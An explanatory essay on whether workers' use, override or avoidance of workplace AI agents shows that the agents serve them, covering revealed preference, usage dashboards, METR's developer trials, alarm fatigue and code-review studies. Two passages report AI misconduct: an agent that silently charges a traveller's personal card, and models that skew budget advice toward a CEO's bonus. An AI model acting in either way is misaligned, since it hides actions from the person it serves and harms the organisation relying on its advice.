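# Whether Workers' Use or Avoidance of an AI Agent Shows That It Serves Them

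## What use and avoidance are supposed to show

An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step work on a person's behalf, such as reading files, operating other software, and drafting, booking or sending things. Employers who give agents to their staff need some way to tell whether the staff benefit. Checking the work itself is slow and expensive, but counting use costs almost nothing because the software already records who opened it and when. Employers and developers therefore often judge agents by whether people use them. People who find an agent helpful will presumably keep using it, and people whom it serves badly will work around it or give it up.

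Suppose an agent at a consultancy drafts the monthly client reports. Nine in ten staff use it every week, but some of them rewrite every draft from scratch without telling anyone. A manager who sees only the weekly figure has no reason to think anything is wrong. The drafts may be bad, or the rewriters may be proud of their own prose or unaware that clients prefer the agent's. They may also use the draft as a checklist of what the report has to cover, in which case it helps them a good deal even though they keep none of its sentences.

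### Serving whom, and in what sense

"Serves its users" can mean at least three things. First, the agent may do what the worker asked, including what the worker evidently meant as well as the literal words. Someone who asks for "the March report", for example, wants the right client's figures in it. Second, the agent may advance the worker's considered interest, meaning what the worker would want on reflection and with knowledge of the results. A junior consultant might ask for a draft every month, get it, and regret two years later never having learned to write one. Third, the agent may improve results, meaning fewer errors, less time per report, and better-informed clients.

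*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes a person's instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences (those shown by behaviour), informed preferences (those the person would have if rational and informed) and interest or well-being. Usage data are direct evidence only of revealed preferences, and the paper gives several reasons to treat these as weak evidence of what is good for someone. Any stretch of behaviour is the best course for many different goals, so an observer cannot infer the person's goal without assuming something about how rational they are. Behaviour also reveals preferences only about choices people actually face. And people lower their wants to fit what they have, so office workers could appear content with a mediocre tool.

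Users may not know what they want until they see some output, according to *SPEAR*, a position paper on how people and agents come to understand each other (Long and Chilton, 2026). The paper also describes an agent that books a flight as asked but, because the company's payment account has expired, charges the traveller's personal card without mentioning it. A traveller who never notices the charge would probably book through the agent again, and would appear in the log as a satisfied repeat user.

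Whether an agent serves people also depends on whose wants count. The consultancy may want reports out faster, the consultant may want to avoid blame for a wrong figure, and the client may want bad news stated plainly. Vendors build some ranking of these parties into the product. OpenAI says it tells its models to put the higher authority first when instructions from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. So when an employer configures the agent, the employer's instructions can override the worker's request by design.

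Developers and workers also differ about what makes a good tool. De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, asked 202 workers and 197 developers which traits an AI system should have for particular tasks. Developers leaned towards fast and basic systems, while workers wanted explainable and precise ones. They also attributed 83% of the workplace incidents they analysed to systems whose traits differed from those workers preferred. That figure deserves some caution because a language model judged the causes from news coverage, but the survey finding does not depend on it.

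An agent can serve the person it answers to at the expense of others. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) gave eight models the same facts about a possible spending cut and varied two sentences about whom the model reported to. The CEO would collect a $250,000 bonus if the company reached an income target. Models reporting to the CEO recommended cuts that were larger by 8.1% of the budget when the company was about to miss the target than when the target was safe. For models reporting to an outside auditor, the increase was 4.3%. The difference is statistically marginal, three of the eight models showed no significant effect, and the panel included models that were already old, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku. A follow-up on four of the models gave a clearer result. With the models still reporting to the CEO, the increase was 12.2% of the budget when the bonus went to the CEO and 4.2% when it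 went to another executive. A CEO would have good reason to keep consulting such an adviser, and heavy use would then accompany worse decisions for the company.

### The behaviours and their traces

Adoption here means starting to use a tool and continuing to use it for real work. Avoidance means any way of not relying on an available tool. It takes four forms, which leave very different traces.

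| Behaviour | What the worker does | Usual trace in the logs | What the logs miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Starts using the tool and continues for real work | Logins, prompts, sessions, completed tasks | Whether the output was any use in the work |
| Non-use | Never starts | None, unless the employer compares the log with a list of everyone who has access | Whether the person refused the tool or never heard of it |
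| Override | Rejects or replaces a particular output, alert or recommendation | A rejection or an edit, if it happens inside the tool | Rewriting in another program |
| Workaround | Gets the work done while bypassing the intended use | Often ordinary-looking activity, sometimes none | The practice itself |
| Abandonment | Gives up the tool after a period of real use | Activity that declines or stops | The reason |

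Consultants who rewrite the agent's drafts without complaining are overriding it. If they do this in a word processor, the agent's log ends with the delivered draft. *Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026), a proposal for measuring how companies take up AI, explains why this gap is so common. Recognising an override requires linking a later human action to an earlier output, and production systems often do not record that link. Workarounds are even harder to detect. A consultant who dislikes the drafting function might paste in last month's finished report and have the agent change the dates, which would register as steady use. To find such practices in hospital record systems, researchers watched people work.

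A decline in activity is ambiguous too. Some agents, once configured, run on a schedule without further prompting. Young observes that human requests fall in the same way whether an organisation has successfully handed work over to such an agent or is abandoning the agent.

Software development comes closest to a full record, because version-control systems store every change to a program. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions between programmers and coding agents. Users kept only 59.4% of the agents' code in the versions they saved. They corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns, and interrupted it in another 4.5%. Yet a language model that rated each session's success out of 100 gave 87.5% of them a score of at least 50. This suggests that frequently overriding an agent can be part of getting good work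 from it.

Acceptance is also hard to interpret in these data. In sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the saved code, users kept 65.0% of its output. Baumann and colleagues do not treat this as a sign of quality, because the agent may have better matched what users wanted, or users may have checked its work less closely. The data may also omit sessions that users abandoned. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if those made up 30% of all sessions and each scored zero, average success would drop from 73.2 to 51.2.

 

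Even a complete record of edits can support different conclusions depending on how it is analysed. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tracked 854,139 lines of code to see whether people modified agents' code sooner than human code. For Devin, an autonomous coding agent, 15 of 22 analyses found that people modified its code sooner when each line counted as independent evidence, but only 3 of 22 did when the analysis allowed for lines in the same project changing together.

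### How dashboards count users

Most employers have much less information than that. Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for Word, Outlook, Teams and similar programs, comes with a dashboard for managers. Microsoft defines an active Copilot user on the dashboard as someone who has taken at least one intentional action in the previous 28 days. For agents within Copilot, the threshold is one agent response in 28 days. A returning user needs one action in each of two consecutive periods.

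Microsoft also has stricter categories. Its *Copilot Usage Segments* reserves the label "habitual" for people with any use in at least nine of the past twelve weeks, so a single action in each of nine weeks is enough. "Power users" must also average 15 or more actions a week. Microsoft calls the two groups "a success measure" and justifies the emphasis on regularity by reporting that consistent users are less likely to lapse. That is useful to know, but it shows only that past use predicts later use. Microsoft's *AI adoption category in Adoption Score* similarly gives full marks to an organisation whose licensed users average 12 active days in 28. GitHub's *Copilot usage metrics API adds cohorts for AI adoption* (2026) places programmers in the top "multi-agent" phase if they use two or more of GitHub's agent products, or its new Copilot app, within the 28-day window.

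The dashboard's estimate of benefit is calculated from the same clicks. Microsoft credits six "assisted" minutes for each document draft, because participants in a study of 147 knowledge workers finished a blog post six minutes faster with Copilot. At the default rate of $72 an hour, the dashboard values each draft at $7.20, even if a consultant deletes it. Microsoft describes the numbers as broad approximations. It also offers a satisfaction rate based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and warns that high use with low satisfaction may mean that people are struggling.

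Young's proposal is an attempt to do better with the same kind of data. An employee who samples an assistant twice a week and one whose work it has restructured both count as active, so Young sorts users into five stages:

- Notice: the person has access but no qualifying activity.
- Attempt: the person has used the tool once.
- Navigate: activity in at least three distinct weeks.
- Transform: at least six active weeks, with 60% of sessions running to twelve or more turns and a task success rate of at least 55%.
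- Embed: the Transform conditions, plus activity in at least 90% of the weeks since first use.

The success condition improves on counting actions because frequent users whose attempts mostly fail can't reach the upper stages. Young tried the method on simulated workforces. In two of them, at least 98% of users reached recurring use, but a quarter of one group and nobody in the other reached the last two stages. An active-user count would miss that difference. Young acknowledges that the thresholds are "unvalidated constructs" and that they were developed together with the simulated failures. The test shows that software can compute the stages, but not whether they mean anything in a real company.

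Young would measure adoption only after an agent has passed capability and safety checks, arguing that adoption figures for a failing agent reflect only "the population's good judgment in avoiding it". The consultancy's manager would therefore need to know much of what they want to find out about the agent before using the method. Young also outlines an extension that would record whether people accepted, overrode or abandoned each piece of the agent's work, or let it through without review. This would reveal the rewriters, but nobody has yet built or calibrated it.

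### From a count to a conclusion

This is a problem of validity. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the classic definition of construct validity, which is how far a measure justifies the conclusions people draw from it about the quality they want to know about. A count of active users is a valid measure of how many people used the tool, but its validity is doubtful when someone treats it as a measure of how much the tool helped. The same applies to counts of tokens, the units of text that models process, which some employers have turned into targets.

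*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) sets out the kinds of evidence that would support inferring from a measure of use that an agent serves workers. The measure should cover everything it stands for, which a count of drafts does not if service includes accuracy. It should track an outside standard, such as errors that clients find. It should also rise and fall with related measures but not with unrelated ones, such as how hard a manager pushes the product. Agreement among indicators is not enough because they may share a bias, as *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) notes. For example, active users, returning users and assisted hours can rise together only because all three come from the same clicks.

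Validity need not be all or nothing. A behaviour can be some evidence without being proof, and the likelihood ratio expresses how much. It is the probability of the observation if the agent serves its users badly, divided by the probability of the same observation if it serves them well. Bayes' rule then gives the update:

odds of a bad agent afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

Suppose half of all agents serve their users badly, and use collapses within a year for 60% of the bad agents and 30% of the good ones, where the cause might be a reorganisation or a rival product. The likelihood ratio is 60/30, or 2. Out of 100 agents, 30 of the 50 bad ones and 15 of the 50 good ones lose their users, so 30 of the 45 collapses involve a bad agent. A collapse therefore raises the probability that an agent is bad from 50% to 67%. This is useful evidence, but an employer who scrapped the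 agent because of it would still have a one-in-three chance of scrapping a good tool.

The answer depends on how common bad agents are to begin with. If only one agent in ten were bad, the same collapse would raise the probability that an agent is bad from 10% to about 18%. The answer depends even more on how much the results of good and bad agents differ. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 95% of good agents and 90% of bad ones get most of the staff to take one action in 28 days. Bad agents are then 0.95 times as likely as good ones to pass that test, so passing it lowers the probability that an agent is bad from 50% to 49%.

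Nobody has such figures for workplace agents in general, and much of the disagreement about use and avoidance is in effect about the ratios. Some people think that workers who are free to drop a tool but keep using it for real work are probably getting something worthwhile from it. Others think that when workers override an agent, work around it or give it up, they are usually responding to a real mismatch between the tool and the job. Sceptics of that second view reply that avoidance mostly comes from workers' own habits, distrust or lack of training, which can keep them from using tools that would help. Still others think that workers may rely heavily on an agent that serves them poorly, because it pleases them or because they cannot easily refuse it.

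## The case that free and lasting use shows a tool is useful

Suppose the consultancy lets its staff write the monthly reports however they like, and a consultant who has tried writing them by hand and with the agent still uses the agent after a year. Nobody rewards them for it, and they could stop at any time. The obvious explanation is that the agent helps. People who hold this view think that a choice someone makes freely and repeatedly, and whose consequences they bear, is better evidence than most of what an employer could get elsewhere, such as a vendor's test scores, though they needn't think it proves anything.

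### Why a choice is evidence

The argument comes from economics. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) describes how Paul Samuelson set out in 1938 to base economics on observable choices instead of utility, which most economists thought they could not measure. The basic inference is that someone who picks one thing when they could have afforded another prefers the thing they picked. Suppose a consultant has $50 a month for software, the agent costs $40 and a library of report templates costs $30. If the consultant buys the agent, they could have bought the library and had $20 left, so the purchase is evidence that they prefer the agent. If the library had cost $60, the same purchase would not show which of the two they prefer.

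People's choices reveal their preferences only if those choices are consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference: if someone chooses X when Y is available, they never choose Y and reject X when both are available. Later economists showed how to build a utility function from a finite list of consistent choices and use it to predict choices people have not yet faced.

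Workers who use a workplace tool mostly give up time. A consultant who spends forty minutes checking the agent's draft could have spent them writing, so this kind of use is better evidence that the tool is useful than a click that takes no time.

Lasting use is also more informative than a first try because random mistakes tend to cancel out over many choices. Suppose a consultant picks the better way of working only 60% of the time, and their mistakes on different reports are unrelated. Over 100 reports, there is a 97% chance that they will use the better way for most of them. But repetition doesn't correct mistakes that come from a fixed false belief about the agent, since the consultant can make the same mistake on every report.

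Workers also know things that evaluators do not. A consultant may know that one client reads only the first page and that another always sends its figures late and then corrects them. An evaluator who scores drafts against a checklist will miss most of this, and a longer checklist wouldn't help much because the details change from client to client. When the consultant uses the agent for the first client but not the second, she is acting on knowledge the evaluator would struggle to collect.

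The claim is that the likelihood ratio between good and bad agents is much larger for free, lasting use than for monthly active users. Suppose 80% of good agents and 20% of bad ones keep most of their users for a year when staff can stop using them without penalty. Seeing an agent keep its users would then lower the probability that it is bad from 50% to 20%. These figures are invented, as were those for the 28-day test, which lowered the probability only to 49%.

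### How use became a measure of success

Researchers studying companies' information systems had adopted a similar idea by the 1970s. In *A Respecification and Extension of the DeLone and McLean Model*, Seddon (1997) traces it to Henry Lucas's 1975 observation that unused systems are failures, from which many people concluded that heavily used systems are successes.

In 1989 Fred Davis proposed what became the technology acceptance model. In the model, people intend to use a system, and so use it, if they believe that it will improve their job performance and that it is easy to use. Davis called the first belief "perceived usefulness". The model was meant to predict behaviour, so even if it is right, use is direct evidence only of what people believe about a system.

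In 1992, William DeLone and Ephraim McLean sorted the many existing measures of information system success into six categories: system quality, information quality, use, user satisfaction, individual impact and organisational impact. In their model, quality leads to use and satisfaction, which affect individuals and then the organisation. Their 2003 revision, summarised in TheorizeIt's *Delone and McLean IS success model*, kept use (or the intention to use) as one of six dimensions and included "net benefits" as another. Researchers had treated use as a sign of success before the 1992 model. Seddon points to 27 studies in DeLone and McLean's 1992 review that measured use by hours, frequency or extent.

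### Programmers who would not work without AI

Some of the best recent evidence for this view comes from an experiment that partly failed. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, was testing how much AI tools speed up experienced open-source programmers. Its earlier trial, in the first half of 2025, had found that tasks took 19% longer with AI. It began a new trial with newer tools in August 2025, when more programmers were using coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

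The new trial had 57 developers with a median of ten years' experience. Ten of them had also taken part in the earlier trial. All the developers worked on their own projects and described each task before starting it. METR then decided at random whether they could use AI for that task, and paid them $50 an hour either way. The developers recorded how long each task took. The data cover more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories.

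| Group | Estimated change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the estimates unreliable because some developers and tasks were missing from the data. A growing share of developers said they would not want to do half their work without AI, which made it harder to recruit and keep participants. Among those surveyed, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks from the study because they did not want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty.

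This probably makes AI look less helpful than it is. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would cut the time by 5% on six and by 50% on the other four, for an average saving of 23%. If the developer submits only the first six, the trial will measure a saving of 5%. Unfinished tasks may have had a similar effect. Some developers were less likely to complete a task if they could not use AI, and one completed none of those tasks. If the abandoned tasks were the slow ones, work without AI would look faster than it really was. METR concludes that its estimates are likely a lower bound on the true effect, but calls the data "very weak evidence" for how much the benefit has grown since early 2025.

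Some of the trial's other problems could bias the result in either direction. Developers said that the quality of their finished code and the number of tests they wrote sometimes depended on whether they had AI. They also chose different kinds of tasks when they had agents, so the agents may have saved time on those tasks without saving time on the work developers most needed to do. Those who worked on something else while an agent was running found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

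An economist could also use the refusals to estimate how much time developers expected AI to save. Suppose a developer plans to do a task anyway, and expects it to take two hours with AI and twenty without. If they submit it to the trial, they have an equal chance of working with or without AI, so they would work eleven hours on average and METR would pay them $550. A developer who holds the task back is therefore turning down about $61 for each of the nine extra hours. If the task would take eight hours with AI and ten without, the pay would be $450 for one extra hour, and almost anyone would submit it. By the same arithmetic, someone who values their time at $100 an hour should hold back only tasks that would take more than three times as long without AI. So developers probably expected very large time savings on the missing tasks, unless they strongly dislike working without AI.

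By the same calculation, the developer would have had no reason to hold back anything at the $150 an hour METR paid in its earlier trial. METR accepts that the lower pay contributed to the problem, though its interviews and surveys suggested that higher expectations of AI were the main cause.

Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, instead takes the refusals as a sign that developers have come to depend on AI so much that they won't work without it. One participant compared going back to manual work to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. That remark fits both interpretations, since an Uber is faster than walking and people who always take one may also lose the habit of walking. The refusals are strong evidence that these developers wanted to keep using AI, but weaker evidence that it saved them time, because they depend on the developers' own estimates.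 In METR's earlier trial, developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

### Tools that workers choose without permission

Employees who use AI tools that their employer has not approved offer a different kind of evidence. *White-collar workers are quietly rebelling against AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a 2025 MIT study in which more than 90% of companies had staff who used their own chatbot accounts for everyday work, in many cases without permission, while only 40% of the companies had official subscriptions. *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (Hale, 2026) reports that by October 2026 half of workers were using unapproved tools every month. Nobody pushes people to do this and it may get them into trouble, so those who do it presumably think the tool is worth the risk.

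However, the risk may be smaller than it sounds. Lichtenberg also reports a survey of 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries by WalkMe, which sells software for increasing the use of other software. In the survey, 78% of executives wanted to discipline unapproved AI use, but only 21% of workers had ever received a warning about AI policy, and 34% did not know which tools their employer had approved. If workers don't know that a tool is forbidden, their use of it doesn't show how much they value it. The MIT figure also counts companies, so a handful of users in each would be enough to produce it.

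Workers may also choose a tool whose risks fall mostly on others. A consultant who pastes a client's accounts into a personal chatbot finishes the report sooner, while the firm carries most of the risk of a leak. That choice may show that the chatbot is good for the consultant, but not that it is good for the firm or its clients.

Workers' use of unapproved tools is most informative when they could have used an approved one instead. If the consultancy offers an agent for free and staff still prefer their own chatbot, that is evidence that the chatbot suits the work better. One industry analyst quoted by Lichtenberg argues that people turn to unapproved tools to make up for gaps in the approved ones. But where an employer offers nothing, using a personal chatbot shows only that people prefer it to having no AI. And workers who reject the official tool don't always replace it with another.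 In the WalkMe survey, 54% had bypassed their company's AI tools in the previous 30 days and done the work by hand.

### Using a system and benefiting from it

Seddon objects that use is a behaviour, whereas a system succeeds by producing benefits. Lucas's unused systems failed because, with nobody using them, they provided no benefits. That does not mean a heavily used system provides many. If the aim is to save time, a better system may get fewer hours of use. An agent that produces a good report from one request will log less activity than one that needs fifteen rounds of correction.

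Seddon defines net benefits as all past and expected benefits minus all costs, including the time people spend learning the system, as judged from a particular party's point of view. So a manager and a worker can agree about everything an agent has done and still disagree about whether it is a success. When use is compulsory, use reflects senior managers' expectations, and more of it may mean only more distress for the staff.

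Seddon makes a similar point about people who stop using a system. Someone may have liked their old word processor very much but replaced it because they expected the new one to be better. The decision depends on the benefit people expect in future, so they may leave a system that has served them well.

Even so, Seddon accepts that voluntary use is an objective sign that whoever decides to use a system thinks its net benefits are above zero. That is true of an agent that saves five minutes a month as well as one that saves ten hours. Seddon also accepts that hours and frequency of use can indicate the size of the benefit if use is voluntary, the systems are similar and the users are similarly skilled. The consultancy could therefore learn something by letting equally experienced consultants choose between two drafting agents, but not by comparing hours spent on an agent with hours spent on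 a spreadsheet.

Heavier use can even accompany worse results. Burton-Jones and Straub (2006), in *Reconceptualizing System Usage*, studied accounting students who had 90 minutes to build a spreadsheet and recommend how to finance a purchase. Independent markers scored the results, and 171 students gave usable answers about how they had worked. Students who spent longer got lower scores (standardised coefficient −0.29). Scores were higher among students who were more absorbed in the work (0.42) and those who made more use of features that suited the task, such as those for testing assumptions (0.47). A measure combining absorption with use of suitable features had a coefficient of 0.51 and explained 26% of the variation in scores, compared with 9% for time alone.

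Burton-Jones and Straub call time spent using a tool a "lean" measure because it leaves out what the person was doing and how. Their "rich" measures include the user, the task or both. For a drafting agent, a rich measure might record whether consultants ask it to compare the new figures with last month's. A token count would be among the leanest measures.

The experiment does not show that spending time on a system does harm, since weaker students may have needed more time. The students also had to use a spreadsheet, so the results concern how much people use a system, not whether they choose to use it. The results therefore do not contradict Seddon's limited version of the view.

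Defenders of use as a measure can also point to *Assessing the Validity of IS Success Models*, which tested DeLone and McLean's model and Seddon's on 274 users of a university's student information system. Use was partly voluntary, and both models fitted the data reasonably well. However, the data came from questionnaires, so they only relate people's reports of their use to their reports of usefulness and satisfaction. They cannot show whether the system improved anyone's work.

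### What choices leave out

Amartya Sen's criticism of revealed preference applies even when people choose freely. *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012) discusses a 1977 essay in which Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. Someone who acts to stop torture because knowing about it makes them feel sick is acting from sympathy, since other people's suffering affects their own welfare. Someone who doesn't feel worse off but acts because they think torture is wrong is acting from commitment. People who act from commitment may choose something that leaves them no better off. A consultant might keep using a mediocre agent because they promised a fair trial to the colleague who built it, or refuse a good one because junior staff would lose practice at writing.

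Sen asked whether a single preference ordering could represent a person's interests, welfare, view of what should be done and actual choices. He wrote that someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool" (reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006).

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's aims or norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with a dinner guest who politely declines the last apple in the bowl but would have taken it if there had also been an orange. This breaks the weak axiom of revealed preference, though nothing is wrong with the guest's reasoning. Similarly, a visitor who would happily stay for tea with a friend leaves when the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine, because the visitor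 has learned something about the friend from the offer. In the same way, consultants might abandon a drafting agent when their employer introduces a second agent that ranks staff, even though the first works as well as ever.

False beliefs can also make people's choices a poor guide to what they like. Beck gives the example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi in the belief that it is avocado. Anyone who concluded that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful would predict Sam's next meal badly. A consultant who wrongly believes that the agent checks its figures against the client's accounts is in a similar position, but may take much longer to discover the mistake, because a wrong figure is harder to notice than the taste of wasabi.

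Revealed preference still has defenders. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, replies that the theory needs to assume only enough about people's minds to describe the options they should be modelled as choosing between. We could then say that Sam chose what looked like avocado. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers the complaint that patterns of choice cannot explain choices by rejecting the view of explanation it assumes. Hédoin (2016), in *Sen’s criticism of revealed preference theory and its ‘neo-samuelsonian critique’*, accepts that the modern theory escapes part of Sen's criticism, but argues that the criticism still matters outside consumer choice and markets. Choosing how to do one's job seems to fall mostly outside both.

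Much of this dispute is about whether preferences are anything more than patterns of choice. An employer does not have to settle that, but does need the more ordinary claim that people's choices are usually good evidence of what benefits them. If preferences are only patterns of choice, "the staff prefer the agent" merely restates the usage log, and does not by itself show that the agent benefits them.

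### Preferences and mistakes

According to a mathematical result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), that claim cannot be derived from behaviour alone. The paper describes a person using a reward function, R, and a planner, p, neither of which can be observed directly. R gives the value the person places on each action in each situation. p turns those values into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and errors. The observable behaviour is a policy, π, and an explanation fits if p(R) = π.

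For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner makes them fit. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that produces this behaviour whatever the person values. Normally one would rule out such tricks by preferring simpler explanations, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that some of the simplest explanations are absurd. Here is how three of them would apply to a consultant who uses the agent every month:

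- The consultant values nothing, and uses the agent automatically.
- The consultant values using the agent for its own sake, and pursues this perfectly.
- The consultant values not using the agent, and always does the opposite of what they want.

A realistic explanation would be that the consultant wants good reports and is a decent but imperfect judge of whether the agent helps. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such an explanation is more complex because it must specify human biases in detail. It also has a mirror image of about the same complexity, in which both the values and the planner are reversed. More data, even a perfect usage log, would not help, since the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

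The result has some weaknesses. It depends on measuring complexity in a "reasonable" programming language, which nobody has managed to define. The claim that realistic explanations are complex is also a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments.

A defender of the view can also reply that no sane manager would believe any of the three explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that people constantly judge each other's preferences and often reach the same answer. But they argue that people do this using shared assumptions about what others want and how sensibly they act, and that these assumptions did not come from observing behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call revealed preference "an often acceptable approximation", and hope that a few modest assumptions and enough data will suffice to work out the rest.

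For workplace agents, the main assumption is that workers are not systematically wrong about whether the tool helps them. That assumption is easier to accept for a programmer whose faulty code crashes within a minute than for a consultant whose client reads a misleading report, says nothing and leaves a year later.

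## The case that avoidance is a warning about the tool

Suppose the consultancy gives its staff a second agent, which checks the figures in each client report and flags any that look wrong. The consultants follow up every flag for the first month, but by the third month most dismiss the flags unread. A researcher in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, would ask how many of the flags had been right before considering laziness, which their manager might suspect. Researchers in the field have spent decades studying operators who ignored or disabled automatic equipment, and have often concluded that the operators had a reason.

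### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

The field's standard vocabulary comes from *Humans and Automation* (1997), in which Parasuraman and Riley reviewed research on how people work with automatic systems. They distinguish four things:

- Use: an operator voluntarily switches automation on or off.
- Misuse: an operator relies on automation too much, and so monitors it badly or lets it bias decisions.
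- Disuse: an operator neglects or under-uses automation.
- Abuse: designers automate a task, or managers introduce the automation, without proper regard for how it will affect the performance of the people working with it.

Parasuraman and Riley think that abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse by operators. If so, low use may result from a decision that someone made long before the workers saw the tool.

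Parasuraman and Riley give a collision between transit trains at Gaithersburg, Maryland, as an example of abuse. They say a policy of refusing drivers manual control in bad weather contributed to the crash. Managers had given the automation authority because they did not trust the drivers to use it well. A log of that railway's trains would have shown heavy use of the automation, since the drivers were not free to turn it off.

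When operators can choose whether to use automation, their choice is affected by trust, workload, risk and confidence in their own skill. They tend to rely on automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves to do the job by hand. A senior consultant might therefore rewrite an agent's good draft that a nervous junior would have sent out. The effect of workload is less clear. Operators say they turn to automation when they are busy, but experiments that made tasks harder often found no change in how much people used it. Deciding whether and how to use an aid also takes effort, which can discourage people from using one that would have helped them.

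These factors interact, and people differ so much that Parasuraman and Riley consider any one operator's behaviour hard to predict. Two of the studies they reviewed found no relationship between what operators thought of automation and how much they relied on it. One consultant's refusal to use an agent may therefore be weak evidence about the agent. If most of the office stops using it in the same month, personal quirks are a less likely explanation.

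### Why people turn alarms off

In 1988 the psychologist Robert Sorkin published a paper called "Why are people turning off our alarms?" Parasuraman and Riley attribute this in large part to false alarms. They blame designers who set an alarm's sensitivity without considering the base rate, which is how often the danger occurs. When a danger is rare, most of the warnings from even an accurate alarm are false.

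Suppose the consultancy's checking agent flags 95% of wrong figures and only 5% of correct ones, and one figure in 1,000 is wrong. Out of 100,000 figures, 100 are wrong and the agent flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 correct figures. The chance that a flagged figure really is wrong is therefore:

95 / (95 + 4,995) ≈ 1.9%

Catching every wrong figure would raise the share of flags that are right to only 2.0%. The developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.1% to make half the flags right. In a firm where one figure in ten was wrong, 68% of the flags would be right without any change to the agent.

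Consultants who follow up every flag will check about 54 figures for each error they find, which takes nearly two hours at two minutes a check. They are probably right to ignore the flags if the typical error is a rounding slip, but finding it is worth two hours if it could lead a client to sell a factory. The manager would see the same rate of dismissed flags in both cases.

*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes the "fail-safe" approach common in safety-related work, in which designers set alarm thresholds very low, accepting many false alarms so that the system misses as few critical events as possible. Operators who hear repeated false alarms may lose trust, respond more slowly and eventually stop responding, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. According to a New York Times report quoted on the food-safety site barfblog, US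 investigators found that train dispatchers had been ignoring 9,000 alarms a week before a 2009 Washington subway crash that killed nine people, and considered this part of the cause.

An alarm that goes off falsely too often may be worse than no alarm. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) cites a 1985 analysis by Sorkin and David Woods, which showed that a person with an alarm may outperform the person alone only when the false-alarm rate is fairly low.

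Experiments on how people respond give more mixed results. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants watched road scenes and used warning sounds to help them spot hazards. In the first experiment, the system sometimes missed a hazard but never gave a false alarm. In the second, it did both, and participants ignored the warnings whether the system was fairly reliable or not. Some earlier studies had found that people responded more to more reliable warnings, while others had found similar responses at different false-alarm rates. One found that drivers did better with false alarms than with perfect warnings, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed something. If people avoid any system that raises false alarms, however many, then their avoidance can't be used to tell a mediocre tool from a terrible one.

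Stanton's *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* tested whether people could pick out the alarms that mattered. These made up 2%, 6% or 10% of the total, and an alarm appeared every one, four or eight seconds. The proportion didn't affect how well people detected the important alarms, but the pace did. However, finding those alarms was the participants' task, whereas consultants with reports to finish can decide that looking isn't worth the trouble. The study is therefore better evidence of people's ability to find important alarms than of their willingness to look. The effect of pace suggests that consultants may also have dismissed flags because the agent delivers them all at once.

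### Programmers who reject an agent's comments

The best recent evidence on why workers reject an AI agent's advice comes from code review, the practice of checking a programmer's proposed change before adding it to a project. Agents now do some of this checking and leave comments that programmers can act on, dispute or ignore.

Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, studied 31,073 comments by an agent called CodeRabbit, together with developers' replies. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments, discussed another 7.3% with colleagues and rejected 56.3%. The rejections fell into two groups:

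| Reason for rejection | Share of rejections |
|---|---|
| Invalid: the problem did not exist | 43.3% |
| Invalid: outside the scope of the change | 10.0% |
| Invalid: someone had already dealt with it | 4.7% |
| Valid, but the developer had chosen a simpler solution on purpose | 23.7% |
| Valid, but the developer preferred another style | 18.3% |

About a third of all comments in the study were therefore both rejected and invalid. Even the valid ones often didn't fit what the developer was trying to do. In one case, CodeRabbit correctly identified a possible error and recommended handling it, but the developer replied that they did not want error handling in a prototype.

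These figures depend mostly on the developers' own judgment. Lin and colleagues developed the categories by hand from 297 comments, then had a language model classify the rest using each comment and its reply. A real bug that a developer wrongly dismissed could therefore be counted as a false positive. Still, some evidence suggests that developers reject fewer comments as quality improves. Between September 2023 and September 2025, the share of comments that developers accepted rose by about half a percentage point a month, and invalid comments made up a falling share of the rejections. Mere dislike of taking advice from a machine would not explain these changes, unless developers were also getting used to it.

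The sample leaves out a lot of avoidance. CodeRabbit had left 332,693 comments in the chosen projects, and developers replied to only 9% of them. Lin and colleagues also excluded projects with 20 or fewer code changes that mentioned CodeRabbit, to remove those that had tried it briefly and stopped. The excluded projects may well have included the teams most dissatisfied with the agent.

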